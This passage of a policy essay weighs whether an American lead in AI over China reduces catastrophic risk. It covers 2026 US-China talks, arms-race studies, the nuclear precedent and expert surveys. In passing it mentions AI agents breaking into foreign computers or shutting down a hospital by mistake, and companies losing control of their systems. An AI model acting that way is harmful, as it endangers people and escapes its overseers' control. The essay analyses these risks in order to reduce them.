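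Amodei's appeal in September won public support from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. This suggests that competitors would accept a slowdown if all of them took part, but it doesn't show that any of them would slow down alone enough to hurt itself. Trump rejected the idea. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States had to be before it could slow down, nobody gave her a clear answer. If the required lead is always larger than the present one, the United States will never use its lead to slow down for safety.

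The underlying disagreement is about how long the safety work takes. Amodei thinks one or two extra years could make a great difference. ChinaTalk estimates that the United States would have a lead of 13 or 14 months if China couldn't follow it, which might come close to being enough under Amodei's view. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, longer than any American lead could provide, which would probably make an agreement with China necessary.

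### What governments agreed

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments' statements. The American statement calls it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while China's uses the ordinary term.

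Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The incident channel needs more work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and both would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. A likely example of an incident to pass on would be an AI agent that broke into computers in the other country.

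Later that month Trump and Xi met again in China. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. The agreement Bessent described would go further than the November 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which appeared in writing but covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

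Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Trump administration moved the same week to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. The two governments can evidently discuss accidents while trying to hold each other back. But none of these agreements requires either country to slow down, and there is no evidence so far that the American lead led China to negotiate. McGuire thinks the narrow gap makes agreement harder because China still hopes to catch up. A wide gap could make agreement just as hard if it left the United States with no reason to make concessions.

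The talks are most relevant to preventing an accidental war. If an AI agent shut down a Chinese hospital by mistake, a quick message from Washington might prevent retaliation, regardless of which country had the better models. A channel for such messages would do much less to stop a company from losing control of its system.

### Arms races and expert opinion

The political scientist Michael Wallace (1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. An arms race preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those (82 per cent) led to war. Of the 71 disputes without an arms race, three (4 per cent) led to war.

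When Paul Diehl (1983) measured military build-ups differently and avoided counting one large war as many separate disputes, the link between mutual build-ups and war mostly disappeared. He found that a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and that 10 of the 13 wars in his data had no such build-up before them. Any remaining link may run the other way, with countries buying weapons because they expect a war.

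These studies concern races rather than leads. Stuart Bremer (1992) compared pairs of countries over the same 150 years and found war less likely when one was overwhelmingly stronger than the other. That supports the case for leading, but a large country and a small neighbour are a poor model for two nuclear powers, and a stable difference in strength may have a very different effect from one that is growing quickly.

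The early nuclear age is a closer parallel. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, a much longer lead than it now has in AI. It didn't turn that lead into lasting control of the technology. Its plan for international control failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, though no nuclear war followed.

Fear of a rival can also persist after evidence shows it is unfounded. Allied scientists began work on the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one. By late 1944 the Allies had evidence that Germany was nowhere near success, but the project continued, and Joseph Rotblat was the only prominent physicist who left because of that evidence. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a Soviet missile lead that turned out not to exist. Intelligence about a rival is therefore useful only if leaders will change course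 when it shows that the rival is less of a threat than they feared.

Surveys provide more evidence about the dangers of AI than about who should lead. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 5 per cent. Seventy-three per cent saw substantial or extreme cause for concern about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, and the same share did about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations.

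About 35 per cent of the researchers thought slower AI progress would be best for humanity, 38 per cent preferred faster progress and 27 per cent preferred the current pace. Only about 15 per cent of those invited took part, and they answered well before the incidents of 2026. Grace's team didn't ask whether it would be safer for one country to be far ahead, so the survey doesn't show whether a lead makes catastrophe less likely.

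### When a lead would help

Loss of control becomes less likely if the leader slows down before its systems become too dangerous and gains enough time for the necessary safety work. The other American companies have to slow down too, or the closest of them will take the lead. The leader also has to protect its models from theft and share its safety methods with followers, including Chinese ones. Otherwise, its caution only postpones the danger until a careless follower reaches the same capability.

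A lead reduces misuse if defenders receive the strongest models first and use the head start. Six months may be enough to find and fix many of the software flaws that cyber attacks exploit, although hospitals and small firms are often slow to install fixes. A lead helps much less against biological weapons, because new vaccines, protective equipment and disease monitoring can take years to put in place. In both cases, the benefit ends when a competitor releases a similarly capable model without adequate safeguards.

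Whether a lead in AI prevents war depends on how the rival sees it. A lead is more likely to deter an attack if the rival can still defend itself and doesn't expect the leader to use AI to disarm it. Secure nuclear forces help with this, as would inspections that both sides trust and a channel for communicating about incidents. The situation is least stable when the lead is growing quickly towards a decisive advantage and the rival believes it has little time left to act.

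A lead in AI reduces the risk of permanent concentration of power only if the leader faces stronger restraints than its rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American victory would lead to permanent abuse of power 5 per cent of the time and a Chinese victory 30 per cent. If one of them were certain to win permanently, raising the American chance of winning from 60 to 80 per cent would lower the average risk from 15 to 10 per cent. But if the effort to get so far ahead raised the chance of a permanent victory by either side from 20 to 40 per cent, the overall risk would rise from 3 to 4 per cent. A lead is therefore safest when courts, legislatures and competing companies can still restrain whoever holds it.
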